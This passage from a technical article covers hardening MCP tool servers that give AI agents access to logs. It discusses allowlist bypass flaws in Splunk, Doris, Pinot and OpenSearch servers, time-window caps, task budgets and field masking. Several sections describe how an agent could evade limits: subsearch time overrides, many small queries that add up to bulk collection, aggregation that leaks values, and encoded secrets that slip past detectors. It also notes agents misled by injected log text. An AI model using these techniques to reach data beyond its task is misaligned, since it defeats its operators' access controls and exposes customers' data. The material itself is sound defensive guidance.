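Two days later, deslicer reported that its own server had a similar flaw. Its write-up includes the old function, `sanitize_search_query`, which, despite its name, only removed surrounding spaces and added the word `search` at the start if necessary. It left the rest of the query unchecked, including anything in square brackets. The write-up also describes a replacement that rejects every subsearch, blocks Splunk's internal indexes and allows only approved commands, and it shows 25 passing tests.

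The validator in deslicer's *security.py* does much less. In shortened form, its main check is:

```python
FORBIDDEN_COMMANDS = {
    "collect", "outputlookup", "outputcsv", "delete",
    "sendemail", "script", "run",
}

for cmd in FORBIDDEN_COMMANDS:
    if re.search(r"\b" + re.escape(cmd) + r"\b", query_lower):
        # refuse the query
```

This is a deny list of seven words, and the code looks for them anywhere in the query, so it catches a forbidden command inside a subsearch. But it also blocks a harmless search for the error message "backup script failed", because the message contains the word "script". It can't find a forbidden command inside a macro, because Splunk inserts the macro's text after the check.

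By 8 December the project had changed its argument. deslicer's *Security Vulnerability Analysis* (2025) says that the Splunk flaw does not affect its server, because the server has no allowlist to bypass. The server sends the user's credentials and leaves access control to Splunk, which gives a subsearch the same permissions as the rest of the query. The project still forbids the seven commands because they change data or act outside Splunk, which it thinks should require an explicit decision by the user.

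This argument is sound for the user's permissions, but it does not address an agent that reads more than its task needs or follows an injected instruction. The change also left two contradictory descriptions of the server in its documentation, and a company that relied on the earlier one would believe that the server blocks subsearches.

### Checks that covered only part of the query

The security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool and reported vulnerabilities in three, which connect agents to Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. Akamai calls these representative of a broader problem, but an automated search may miss many such flaws, so the review cannot establish how common they are. The Alibaba case was simpler than the other two because one of the server's components had no login and did not check queries. Alibaba decided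 not to fix it.

The server for Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, verified the user's login token, assigned one of four clearance levels and validated each query. But its query function also accepted a database name, which it did not validate, and put that name in front of the query to make the final SQL. The validator checked only the first part of this SQL, so an attacker could use the name to add SQL that the rules should have blocked.

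Akamai contacted Apache on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December. Chen (2026), in *CVE-2025-66335*, announced the flaw on 17 April and gave version 0.6.1 as the fix. Akamai says an attacker could run arbitrary commands on the database, but Apache rated the flaw moderate. OSV's *CVE-2025-66335*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists a score of 5.3, which assumes a limited loss of confidentiality and no changes to data.

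Version 0.6.1 also fixed a related flaw, which Kirs (2026) announced on 22 June in *CVE-2025-66336*. When a user looked up metadata, such as table names, the server pasted the database name they supplied straight into a SQL query. It then ran the query without passing on the user's authorisation, so the user could see metadata from other databases. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 8.1 (high) in its *CVE-2025-66336* (2026).

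The server for Pinot, a database for frequently updated data such as logs, checked only that a query began with SELECT. This blocked queries that began with a command to delete a table, but a SELECT query could read any table the account could reach. The server also accepted connections from the network without a login. Akamai contacted StarTree, the server's developer, on 30 September 2025, and StarTree added an optional login two weeks later.

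According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), the login was off by default until version 3.1.0, released on 25 May 2026. That version accepts outside connections only when the login is on. It also replaces the SELECT check with a parser that accepts a single read-only statement.

This flaw, CVE-2026-49257, has the maximum severity score of 10.0 because of the missing login and shared account, not the weak SELECT check. Anyone who could reach the server could use its credentials, which usually belonged to a privileged account. They could also call a tool that reloaded the server's list of permitted tables and showed the old and new versions. Agents should not be able to call tools that manage an allowlist.

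### A deny list in OpenSearch

OpenSearch's SQL plugin can query outside data sources through Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. The plugin has a deny list that is meant to block certain SQL features. AWS's *CVE-2026-18428* (2026) explains that the component handling these queries did not restrict them enough, so a user could bypass the list through the direct query endpoint. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18428 Detail* (2026), the user could run arbitrary code on the Spark machines.

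AWS published the flaw on 13 August 2026 with a severity score of 8.7 (high). It affects versions 2.13 to 3.6 of the open-source plugin, but only if a company uses direct queries to outside sources. Versions 2.19.6 and 3.7 fix it, and AWS has released an update for its managed service. AWS advises companies to let only trusted users send such queries until they install the fix. That should exclude any agent that reads logs, because outsiders can influence the agent through text they write to the logs.

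Splunk's security release six days later lists one flaw in its tool server, CVE-2026-76404. The credential management code loaded stored data without checking its type, so a user with the administrator role could run commands on the operating system. Splunk rated the flaw 9.1 (critical) and fixed it in version 1.2.1. The flaw did not involve the allowlist, but it still affects any company that stopped upgrading at version 0.2.4, which fixed the subsearch problem.

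### Why the same error recurs

The allowlists in Splunk, Doris and Pinot all failed because one program checked the query and another ran it, and the two parsed it differently. Splunk's check missed commands in the subsearch, which Splunk then ran. The Doris validator checked only the first part of the SQL, but the database ran the rest too. The Pinot check examined only one word of the query, although the query's meaning depended on all the others. The OpenSearch flaw may have the same cause, but AWS's description is too brief to confirm it.

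Adding more forbidden words or patterns does not solve this, because the checker still does not parse the query. It should use the same parser as the log store, or one that accepts only a small part of the language and rejects the rest. It should then run the query it generated from the syntax tree, as in query rewriting. The checker also needs maintenance, as when Splunk's server began accepting SPL2 and its checks had to cover a second language.

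The log store enforces its own permissions while it runs the query, so a tool server that misreads the query cannot change what the log store allows. The tool server's allowlists can then narrow access further, and a mistake in them is less serious.

### Letting the agent fill in a template

A tool server can avoid most of this checking by accepting no free-form queries. Instead, a developer writes a template, and the agent supplies only the parameters:

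```
SELECT timestamp, service, message
FROM app_logs
WHERE service = ?
  AND timestamp BETWEEN ? AND ?
ORDER BY timestamp
LIMIT 100
```

Each question mark is a placeholder for a value, here a service name and two times. The database receives the values separately from the SQL, so it treats them as data. If the agent sends SQL code as the service name, the database looks for a service with that name.

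This protection is lost if the server pastes the parameters into the query text. GCVE, a vulnerability database, records such a flaw in Splunk dashboards before version 9.0. An attacker could bypass Splunk's warnings about risky commands by putting the commands in a form value that the dashboard inserted into a search. Placeholders also generally can't stand for the name of a table or database, so a server that lets the agent choose one, as the Doris server did, has to check the name against a list of permitted names.

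Working at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov tested a design based mostly on templates (*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, 2026). They gave language models a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and 30 minutes of logs from a web server. One set of logs covered an attack that included repeated attempts to guess a password, and the other covered a period without attacks.

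The first of three model calls received the alert and a summary of the network logs. It chose up to four prewritten queries, which found, for example, the most common alerts and the addresses that caused the most alerts. It also had to choose keywords for searching the text logs, and could write one SQL query of its own. The second call summarised the results, and the third classified the activity as malicious, benign or uncertain. If the third call returned a request for more evidence, the process could run once more.

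The prewritten queries used placeholders, a fixed time range and a limit of one to five rows. The model's own query had to be a single SELECT from one table, with a row limit and no unsafe keywords. Eilertsen and colleagues ran each of four models 100 times on each set of logs. For comparison, they also asked the models for a verdict from the alert and summary alone. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

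| Model | Attack, summary only | Attack, with queries | No attack, summary only | No attack, with queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 94 | 14 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 81 | 100 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 95 | 63 | 85 |

With queries, the models recognised the attack in 92.5 percent of runs on average, and they called harmless activity malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. They were less useful for dismissing false alarms. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time there was no attack, so an analyst would still have had to investigate all of those cases. Gemma's perfect score on harmless activity without queries means little, because it called everything benign.

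These results show that a few restricted queries can be enough to recognise a simple attack. They do not show that templates work as well as free-form queries, since no model had unrestricted access to the logs. The models without queries had very little evidence, so "uncertain", which accounted for 264 of their 400 wrong verdicts on the attack, was a reasonable answer. Eilertsen and colleagues tested only one attack scenario and describe their system as a proof of concept. The results also do not show how much the prewritten queries contributed compared with the model's own query, which relied partly on the kind of keyword check that has failed elsewhere.

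Templates suit routine questions and unattended agents, where a developer can predict the queries, but they don't control what the matching records contain. In one of the study's example runs, the model filled in a search pattern that included "password" and explained that it was looking for plaintext credentials. The search made sense for investigating an attack, but any passwords it found would have gone into the model's context. The shop's template has the same problem even with a harmless parameter, because it returns the message field, where the error handler writes customers' bearer tokens.

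## What do time-window caps and size limits prevent?

The shop's template returns at most 100 records per call, but the agent sets the start and end times, so it can search any period still in the log store. If the shop keeps its logs for 90 days, an agent investigating a problem from one night can read three months of customers' error messages. A time-window cap limits how far back a query may search or how long a period it may cover. Servers usually combine it with limits on how much a query returns, how long it runs and how often the agent may call.

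### What each limit protects

A time-window cap can limit how far back a query may reach, or how long a period it may cover, wherever that period lies. Loki has a setting for each, which its code documentation on pkg.go.dev calls the maximum lookback and the maximum query length. Splunk also has both settings. According to *authorize.conf*, Splunk's reference page for role settings, an administrator sets them for each role, and neither applies by default.

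| Limit | In Splunk | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest permitted date | `srchTimeEarliest`, per role, off by default | Keeps older records from the agent |
| Longest span per query | `srchTimeWin`, per role, off by default | Makes each search cheaper and slows bulk collection |
| Rows returned | 1,000 events per call to the tool server | Slows the copying of whole records |
| Running time | One minute per call to the tool server | Protects the server from load |
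| Calls per minute | Set in the tool server, off by default | Protects the server from load and slows bulk collection |

Only a limit on the earliest searchable date protects confidentiality by itself. If the agent's role cannot search before 23 September, no number of queries should return a record from 22 September.

The span limit is weaker because Splunk counts the span back from the latest time in the query, so the agent can move the period. In IRHM73's thread *Restrict User Search Period* on Splunk's forum, another user explained that under a 90-day limit, a search ending on 15 February would reach back to 17 November, while one ending on 1 February would reach back to early November. The setting does little more than help avoid slow searches, which is the purpose that user gave for it.

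A query's running time is almost unrelated to how sensitive its results are. A search for one customer's bearer token may finish in milliseconds, while a harmless count over a year of logs takes minutes.

### Applying the cap to every part of a query

To enforce a cap, the server intersects the period the agent asked for with the period it may search. If the agent requests records from s to e, and its permitted period runs from a to b, the server searches this range:

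```
start = max(s, a)
end   = min(e, b)
```

If the start of the range is not before its end, no permitted time remains and the server refuses the query. Otherwise, it checks the length of the range against the span limit. For example, at 08:00 UTC on 7 October, an agent limited to the past seven days can search back to 08:00 on 30 September. If it asks for all of September, the server searches only the last 16 hours of the month. The server should return the range it searched with the results, or the agent may conclude that nothing happened earlier.

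As with other mandatory conditions, the server has to do this in every branch of the query. Suppose the agent writes:

```
search index=app-logs service=payments-api "401" earliest=-8h
    [ search index=auth-logs outcome=failure earliest=-90d
      | fields client_ip ]
```

A badly written tool server might pass this text to Splunk unchanged and set a 24-hour range outside it. Splunk's *Specify time modifiers in your search* says that a range written in the query overrides the one selected in the web interface, and that a range in the main search does not apply to subsearches. Splunk's *Timestamps and time ranges* confirms that a subsearch keeps its own range. If Splunk treats the tool server's outer range the same way, the main search covers eight hours and the subsearch 90 days of auth-logs.

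In Splunk, a query can also set `earliest=0`, which makes the search ignore time altogether, or join several time ranges with OR, as in Splunk's example of a search that skips the hour after midnight. That example uses the operators `<` and `>=`, although Splunk's *Time modifiers* lists only `=` and `!=` as supported. The tool server should therefore refuse any time condition it cannot interpret. It can also add an ordinary condition on `_time`, the field that holds each record's time, directly after the first command of every branch. This condition removes records outside the allowed window even if the query's `earliest` would include them.

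Splunk enforces its role limits itself, but they have gaps. If a user has several roles, Splunk uses the least restrictive limit, so a user whose roles allow 30 seconds, 60 seconds and one hour gets one hour. Neither time limit applies to real-time searches, so an agent's role should not be able to run them. The reference page does not mention subsearches, so an administrator should test whether the limits apply to them. An administrator cannot put the date limit in a role's search filter instead, because these filters do not accept time operators.

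Saved searches need the same check. Splunk's *Run Saved Search* tool accepts a new start and end time from the caller, so the caller can override an eight-hour range stored with the search.

### Late records, missing timestamps and time zones

A log store can record both when an event happened and when its record arrived. In Splunk, `earliest` refers to the event time and `_index_earliest` to the arrival time. A cap meant to protect old data should use event time, because a cap on arrival time would let the agent read a year-old log that someone imported this morning.

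Event time can be wrong too. If a record has no timestamp, Splunk gives it the time of indexing, so a year-old log imported today without timestamps would look like today's whether the cap uses event time or arrival time. The shop should import such logs into an index that the agent cannot search. Young's *Splunk Index Earliest and Index Latest* recommends using arrival time to find records stored with the wrong event time. The agent can filter by arrival time as long as the cap on event time still applies.

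Time zones can shift a search by hours. Splunk stores times as seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, but people give times in their own zone. Sumo Logic's *Time Range Expressions* explains that its log search uses the browser's time zone or one from the user's preferences. If an engineer in London asks in early October about 22:00 to 06:00 last night, she means 21:00 to 05:00 UTC, because British clocks are an hour ahead. An agent that sends her times as UTC misses the first hour. The tool server should accept only times with an explicit offset and convert them before applying the cap. It should also measure the cap in hours rather than calendar days, because the day the clocks go back in London, 25 October 2026, lasts 25 hours.

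### Why Elasticsearch cannot store a rolling window in a role

Elasticsearch could enforce a date limit through document-level security, with a role query that matches only recent records. But the query could not set a two-week limit with a range starting at `now-14d`, because date ranges under document-level security cannot contain `now`, according to Elastic's *Security limitations*. In *Issue with document-level security expression and date range*, a user who tried a similar rule reported that `now` worked in ordinary searches, but the role's rule produced an error. The search failed instead of running without the rule, which is the safer outcome.

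A rule can use a fixed start date, but someone has to keep it updated. A rule that starts on 23 September gives a 14-day window on 7 October. If the script that updates the date each day then stops working, the window will have grown to 45 days by 7 November. Searches will still run without errors, so nobody will be alerted to the problem.

A reply in *Range query in doc lvl security*, another forum thread, recommends a separate index for each day. A script adds indexes to an alias and removes them, or changes the list of indexes in the role. If the script stops, the agent can't see new logs, so someone will probably notice quickly. Elastic warns that under document-level security, a user can still count the hidden records that contain a given term. Index permissions avoid this problem.

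The tool server can also calculate the two dates itself and add them to each query as fixed times. This is easier to maintain, but it protects only searches that go through the tool server.

### The limits in two tool servers

According to Splunk's *MCP Server REST command support*, the tool server's limit of 1,000 events applies even when a query specifies unlimited results. Administrators can change the timeout and the default number of rows. Since version 1.3, they can also assign queries to a workload pool, which determines their share of the server's resources. Splunk runs these queries as detached jobs but does not say whether the one-minute limit still applies.

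Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting* explains that administrators can limit total calls and calls to each tool. The server counts calls in fixed one-minute windows, so with a limit of 100, an agent could make 100 calls in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next. Each node counts separately, so three nodes might allow 300 calls a minute.

None of Splunk's documented guardrail settings caps the time range. Because of identity pass-through, Splunk's role limits should still apply if an administrator has set them.

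The open-source server elasticsearch-mcp limits the records returned per search, the number and nesting of groups in an aggregation, and the running time. It rejects deep paging, in which a search skips thousands of results to reach later ones. But its Glama page lists a tool for reading past 10,000 results, so the restriction protects the cluster rather than the data. The page lists no cap on the time range. A third server, described in Glama's *search splunk*, has default start and end times, but the agent can replace them.

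### Why a task needs a cumulative budget

Suppose the shop keeps 90 days of logs and limits each query to 24 hours. An agent can cover all 90 days in 90 calls, which takes less than a minute at 100 calls a minute, the default limit in one third-party Splunk server listed by Glama. If each call returns up to 1,000 rows, the agent can collect up to 100,000 rows a minute, or 6 million an hour. A busy day holds more than 1,000 rows, but the agent can divide it into shorter periods. It never exceeds a limit, because each limit applies to a single query or a single minute.

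If one query returns up to r rows, n queries return up to r × n. To limit the total, the server has to keep a count for the whole task. Splunk's `cumulativeSrchJobsQuota` role setting limits only how many searches a role's users can run at the same time. Radidiya says that Splunk labels the tool server's searches in its audit index, so a company could add them up afterwards, but by then the agent has the data.

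The shop could allow each task 30 searches, 2,000 rows and 48 hours of log time per index. Log time is the total period searched, with each hour counted once. Searching the same eight hours again uses no more log time, but an agent working backwards a day at a time must stop after two days. The payments investigation needed only three searches and a few hundred records. The tool server must assign each task's ID itself and keep a daily total for each user. Otherwise the agent could reset its limits by starting another task or passing the work to a second agent.

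A budget that counts only rows fails when a query summarises records instead of listing them. ES|QL, a query language for Elasticsearch, returns 1,000 rows by default and 10,000 at most. But Elastic explains that this limits the output, and that the query still runs on the full data set. It even suggests aggregation as a way to work within the limit. In Splunk, a short query can put a great deal into each row:

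```
search index=app-logs
| stats values(user_email) by service
```

A query can return one row per service, with each row containing every distinct email address in that service's logs. A shop with 12 services could expose tens of thousands of customers in 12 rows. The budget should also count the size of the results or the number of distinct values in them. The time cap does restrict aggregates, because it limits the records that go into them.

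A budget limits only how much the agent reads. A single administrator's token fits within any budget, and so do the few counts an agent may need to infer a hidden value.

### What a short window hides

Short windows do the most harm to security investigations, because an intrusion may have begun long before anyone noticed it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that this delay, called dwell time, had a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11, in cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. A 14-day window would therefore hide the start of about half of these intrusions, even if the investigation began on the day of detection.

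The median time undetected was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, so at least half of those cases began before the shop's 90 days of logs. Attackers who installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network devices stayed undetected for nearly 400 days. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median to long intrusions through devices that produce little security data. The figures cover only incidents that Mandiant investigated, so they may not represent intrusions in general.

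Suppose an attacker guessed the password of a shop administrator on 16 September and used the account to replace the payment key on 6 October. An agent with a 14-day window would find the replacement and some successful logins before it, but not the hundreds of failed logins on 16 September. It could therefore easily report that the administrator had entered the wrong key.

Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days, which would help investigators but also give agents more to read. An agent limited to 24 hours of logs per query could still search 400 days of logs in four minutes at 100 calls a minute.

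Size limits also interfere with investigations. In a question-and-answer session published by Splunk, a participant complained that the tool server's timeouts could interrupt long searches. If a server returns the first 1,000 of 40,000 failed logins without marking the result as incomplete, the agent may report 1,000 as the total.

### Extending the window with approval

The shop can start each task with a short window and let the agent ask for a longer one. In the example, the agent would request failed logins for the administrator's account since 1 September. The server would hold the search until a person approved it. The approval would cover only that account and period, and it would expire with the task. The approver should see the exact query as well as the agent's reason, because an injected log line could have prompted the request.

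In Splunk, an administrator could temporarily give the user a second role with a longer time limit, since the least restrictive limit among a user's roles applies. Leaving the second role's limit at the default of -1 would keep the old limit in place, while setting it to 0 would remove the limit. But a longer limit also applies to the user's other searches, including those run by other agents acting for the same person. A separate account for approved searches avoids this.

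An approved search can cover a long period without returning much data. A search for one administrator's failed logins over ninety days will probably return fewer records than a single day of app-logs contains, and it would show the password guessing in September.

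## How are sensitive fields and values masked?

A search can pass every check described so far and still return values the agent doesn't need. The payments agent has to read the 401 errors in app-logs, and each of those records also holds a customer's email address, IP address and bearer token. Before returning a record, the server can remove these fields or mask them by replacing each value with something else.

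### Four ways to hide a value

The replacement can be a constant, a hash or a pseudonym. A hash function such as SHA-256 always gives the same output for the same text, and is designed to be hard to reverse. A pseudonym is an arbitrary label, such as `customer-17`. The server assigns the label the first time a value appears, stores both in a table, and reuses the label from then on.

Applied to the email address in the example record, the methods compare as follows (the hash is invented):

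| Method | `user_email` in the result | Did two failures involve the same customer? | Can the shop identify the customer later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Field absent | The agent can't tell | Only from the original record |
| Constant | `[EMAIL]` | The agent can't tell | Only from the original record |
| Hash | `b41e07...` | Yes, if the hashes match | Yes, by hashing its customer list |
| Pseudonym | `customer-17` | Yes, if the labels match | Yes, from the server's table |

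Removal would have been enough for the engineer's original question, because the agent needed only the time, the service and the error code. But suppose she then asks whether the 400 failures affected many customers or a few who kept retrying. The agent now has to count distinct customers, so it needs hashes or pseudonyms. With pseudonyms, the record looks like this:

```
timestamp:   2026-10-06T23:41:07Z
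service:     payments-api
client_ip:   ip-3
user_email:  customer-17
message:     charge failed, card gateway returned 401;
             customer request headers:
             Authorization: Bearer [TOKEN-5]
```

Pseudonyms also let the agent search for the same value in another index. If it searches auth-logs for `ip-3`, the tool server can look up the real address and put it into the query. A search for a hash finds nothing, because the store holds the original value. The server can keep a separate pseudonym table for each task, which stops anyone from combining the results of several tasks, but the agent then can't recognise a customer from last week's notes.

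Every method loses some of the information in the original value. An investigator who sees 203.0.113.24 can look up its network and check whether it belongs to the company. The server can supply some of this information in a new field, such as `ip_origin: external`. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an approach that first sets how useful the answer must be, then discloses as little as possible. For the shop, that would mean listing the questions an agent has to answer and choosing the least revealing form of each field that still lets the agent answer them.

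### Before storage, in the store or in the tool server

| Where masking happens | Who no longer sees the value | Who can recover it | What remains on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before storage | Everyone who reads the log | Nobody, unless the company keeps a key or table | The masked value |
| When the store answers | Users whose role the rule covers | Users with an exempt role | The original |
| In the tool server | The agent and its model's provider | Anyone who can query the store directly | The original |

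Masking data before storage protects it most, and is the only option that helps if someone steals the disks. Splunk (2025) added Edge Processor, which masks data close to its source, to version 10.0 of its self-hosted product. Splunk's hosted service can mask records as they arrive, using rules called Ingest Actions. Live Capture, a preview tool for writing these rules, ignores index permissions, so anyone who can use it sees incoming records before they are masked. Splunk recommends against using it with sensitive data.

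Irreversible masking also removes the value for investigators. *Proteus* (2026) presents a reversible alternative for device logs. The device finds personal data with ten pattern searches per log entry and replaces each value with an encrypted token, which a server holding the key can decrypt. In a test on 30.3 million Android log entries, the device spent more time finding the data than encrypting it.

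Masking at query time works on records already stored and can differ by role. But the original values stay on disk, so one misconfigured role can expose them all.

### Why free text is harder than named fields

A rule that masks `client_ip` hides the customer's IP address in every record with that field. No such rule exists for the bearer token, because it appears inside the message, which can contain any text. The server has to find where the token begins and ends.

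The same value can also appear in both places. Splunk's *Fields and field values* warns that a rule for a named field leaves the copy in `_raw`, which holds the original text of the record, so an administrator needs another rule for that text. Splunk's *Examples of searches with field filters* gives this one:

```
s/patient_name=[^ ']+/REMOVED-NAME/
```

It replaces `patient_name=` and everything after it up to the next space or quotation mark. This fully masks `patient_name=AlexMartin`, but if a program writes `patient_name=Alex Martin`, the surname stays in the result.

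Detectors look for secrets in free text in four main ways. **Patterns** describe the form of a value. For example, `Bearer [A-Za-z0-9._-]+` finds the token in the shop's record. Patterns work well for credentials with a distinctive prefix, but less well for passwords, which can be any string.

**Randomness** helps with strings that have no fixed form. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c:

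```
H = -Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)
```

The shop's token, `EXAMPLE-9f3c71`, has an entropy of 3.66 bits per character. The harmless service name `payments-api` scores 3.25, and the password `password1` scores 2.95. Any threshold low enough to mask the password therefore also masks the service name. Random request IDs score about as high as tokens, and investigators need them to follow a request from one service to another.

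**Checksums** are digits or letters that the issuer calculates from the rest of the value. Payment card numbers must pass the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the resulting digits and checks that the total is a multiple of ten. About nine in ten random numbers fail it. Most passwords and many tokens have no checksum.

**Trained models** use the surrounding words to identify sensitive values. A model can classify "Tuesday" as a password in "I reset it to Tuesday" and as a day in "failed on Tuesday". It needs labelled examples and more computing time than a pattern, so some designs run patterns first and then use the model to check the matches.

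### How accurate the detectors are

Two percentages describe a detector. Recall is the share of real secrets that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real secrets. The F1 score combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues that recall matters more than precision, because a missed secret can lead to a breach. That is reasonable for source code, where a developer can dismiss a false alarm. In a log search, the server masks the value automatically, so a false alarm can hide a request ID needed to diagnose the fault.

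*SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant test because it used logs. The team labelled 32,000 log lines and trained a detector on top of CodeBERT, a language model for code. They evaluated it on 16 log datasets, and it did better than the best patterns they could collect from research, open-source projects and industry. After training on 100 examples from the target dataset, the detector found 99.5 percent of the sensitive values, with an F1 score of 98.4 percent. If both figures come from the same test, its precision was about 97 percent.

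At that recall, a search returning 2,000 sensitive values would still show the agent about ten of them. The test also provides little evidence about whether the shop's token would be detected, because Aghili and colleagues' list of targets doesn't name passwords or access tokens. It covers IP and MAC addresses, host names, file paths, IDs, URLs, usernames, port numbers and configuration details.

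Tests of secret detection mostly use source code. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses 3,000 strings that patterns had flagged, half of them real secrets. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, classified them with an F1 score of 98.5 percent. That score excludes secrets the patterns missed, and it depends on the even split. If only one flagged string in a hundred were a real secret, and the model made errors at the same rate on real secrets and false alarms, its precision would fall to about 40 percent.

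The labels in benchmarks for secret detection are also uncertain. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 194 credentials from the JavaScript files of 113 company applications. One language model proposed 247 candidates, and a second, GPT-5.5, classified 207 of them as secrets. An analyst then found 27 of the final 194 that the first model had missed. *SecretSifter* (2026) evaluates a detector for web traffic on a similar set from a single organisation. The detector's developer knew which types of credential were common there and wrote rules with them in mind, and the paper warns that the detector's recall may not carry over to other data.

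None of these figures measures how many bearer tokens a detector would miss in the shop's error messages, so the shop should test the detector on its own logs, with fake secrets inserted where real ones tend to appear.

### Encoded, split and truncated values

Programs often transform a value before logging it. In a web address, `m.keller@example.com` can become `m.keller%40example.com`. In Base64, a common encoding that needs no key, it becomes `bS5rZWxsZXJAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20=`. A pattern for email addresses misses both. The detector can decode such text and check again, but it may have to repeat this if a program encoded the value more than once.

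A tool server that checks one log record at a time may detect fewer secrets than a scan of a whole file. A logging system may split a long message into two records, each with half a token, and some detectors need related values to appear together. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) found that the scanner TruffleHog detected 67 percent of credentials that stood alone in a file, 83 percent when each came with its companion secret, and 100 percent when a file held several. TruffleHog detected Amazon Web Services credentials only when the matching secret key was present, and then it detected all of them. In a settings file that resembled real code, it detected 83 percent of credentials overall.

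Whether a scanner detects a secret can also depend on the character that follows it. The same study kept a credential fixed and changed only the next character, testing 16 that are common in real source code. Gitleaks, another scanner, failed to flag the credential with 8 of them. A token that loses its last few characters to truncation can also fail a length or checksum test while still revealing most of its contents.

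A query can also split a value, such as by returning the first and second halves of a token in separate columns. A tool server that checks only the final result would probably miss both halves. Masking in the store avoids this if it runs before the query's own functions.

### Why a plain hash can be reversed

Someone can recover a value masked with SHA-256 by hashing guesses until one matches, even though the hash can't be reversed directly. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible addresses. A modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it can try them all in seconds. A longer hash doesn't help, because the number of possible inputs stays the same. There are far more possible email addresses, but someone with a list of the shop's customers only has to hash the addresses on that list.

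The standard remedy is a keyed hash, or HMAC, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that nobody without the key can check a guess at the original value. Aghili and colleagues cite earlier work that masked IP addresses this way. The tool server can hold the key and create a new one for each task.

A keyed hash has limits too. Anyone who obtains the key can still test guesses. Equal values also get equal hashes, so someone who knows which customer has the most failed payments can identify that customer's hash. An outsider can also learn a hash by planting a value in the log. If he types m.keller@example.com into the shop's login form at 03:12 and later sees the masked log, he can find that address's hash in the failed login at that time. If each task uses a new key, he can use that hash only within that task.

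A keyed hash also hides which addresses belong to the same network. CryptoPAn, a scheme that Aghili and colleagues describe, preserves this information. If two addresses share their first 24 bits, so do the masked versions. An agent could then see that 50 failed logins came from one network. But attackers can work out the original addresses by sending traffic that they can recognise in the masked log.

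### Field-level security in Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch can remove fields by role. The shop could give its payments agent this rule for app-logs:

```
"field_security": {
  "grant": [ "timestamp", "service", "message" ]
}
```

The agent would see neither `client_ip` nor `user_email`, so it could find the rejected credential but not count the affected customers. An administrator can instead grant all fields and list exceptions. Like any deny list, this misses sensitive fields that a developer adds later.

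This rule leaves the token visible because it grants access to the whole message. Without the message, the agent can't see the 401 error. The shop could copy the error code into a separate field, such as `status_code`, when records arrive, and grant access to that field instead of `message`. This works for known errors, but an unfamiliar fault may be described only in the message text.

Elastic says that some metadata, including each record's `_id`, stays readable under any field rule. A program that uses email addresses as record IDs would expose them. When a user has several roles, the broadest access applies, as with document-level security, so a second role that grants access to the same index without field rules makes every field visible.

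### Splunk's field filters

Splunk's *Protect PII, PHI, and other sensitive data with field filters* describes field filters, which cover most of the methods above. A field filter can delete a field, replace it with a constant, hash it with SHA-256 or SHA-512, or edit the record's text with a pattern. It changes search results but not the stored data. Filters apply to every role except those an administrator exempts.

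The hash has the weakness described above, because Splunk's configuration reference lists `sha256()` and `sha512()` with no place for a key. For data that needs the strongest protection, Splunk recommends deleting the value or replacing it with a constant. In the forum thread *Can I replace a field at parsing stage with a hash*, the user _karlo asked how to hash a field with his own salt (extra text added before hashing) before Splunk writes the data to disk. The accepted answer pointed him to a separate app.

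Some Splunk commands read the index files directly instead of the records, and can return values that a filter should hide. Splunk therefore disables certain commands on any index with a filter, and the list has become shorter:

| Version | Released | Disabled commands |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | Before 10.0 | `mpreview`, `mstats`, `tstats`, `typeahead`, `walklex` |
| 10.0 | 28 July 2025 | `mpreview`, `mstats`, `tstats` |
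| 10.2 | 15 January 2026 | `mpreview`, `mstats` |
| 10.4 | 18 May 2026 | `mpreview`, `mstats` |

The documentation for 9.4 is inconsistent. Splunk's *Use field filters in searches*, which covers versions 9.3.0 to 9.4.2, already lists only three disabled commands, but according to the Splunk release notes, 10.0 was the first version to permit `typeahead` and `walklex`. Releasebot's *Splunk Release Notes* (2026) reports further changes to field filters in version 10.6, released on 30 September. Administrators should therefore check the list of disabled commands for their installed version.

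The loss of `tstats` was the most serious for investigators because the command quickly computes statistics over large indexes and searches accelerated data models, the prepared summaries that many security detections use. Splunk (2026) lifted all restrictions on using it in 10.2, but filters still change some of its results. Splunk's *Support for tstats in searches on indexes with field filters* explains that when a search performs a calculation such as a sum or average on a protected field, the filter deletes the field, even if the administrator chose to hash it.

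Filtering also has gaps with the commands that Splunk has allowed again. With `tstats`, `typeahead` and `walklex`, filters protect only values written as `field=value` or `field::value`, and filters on the record's text have no effect. The shop's token follows `Authorization:`, so it is in neither form. A text filter would mask it in an ordinary search, but `walklex`, which lists the terms in an index, could still return it. Splunk's *Support for generating commands* says that filters apply only when a search begins with `search` or one of these three commands. The shop's command allowlist should therefore require `search` as the first command.

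Exemptions are also a risk. According to Splunk's *READ THIS* page on restricted commands, an administrator can exempt a trusted role from a filter, or give the role the `run_commands_ignoring_field_filter` capability, which lets it run the disabled commands on every index. Because of identity pass-through, an agent working for an exempt analyst sees the same unmasked data as she does. If the analyst needs the exemption only for her own work, her agent should use a separate account without it.

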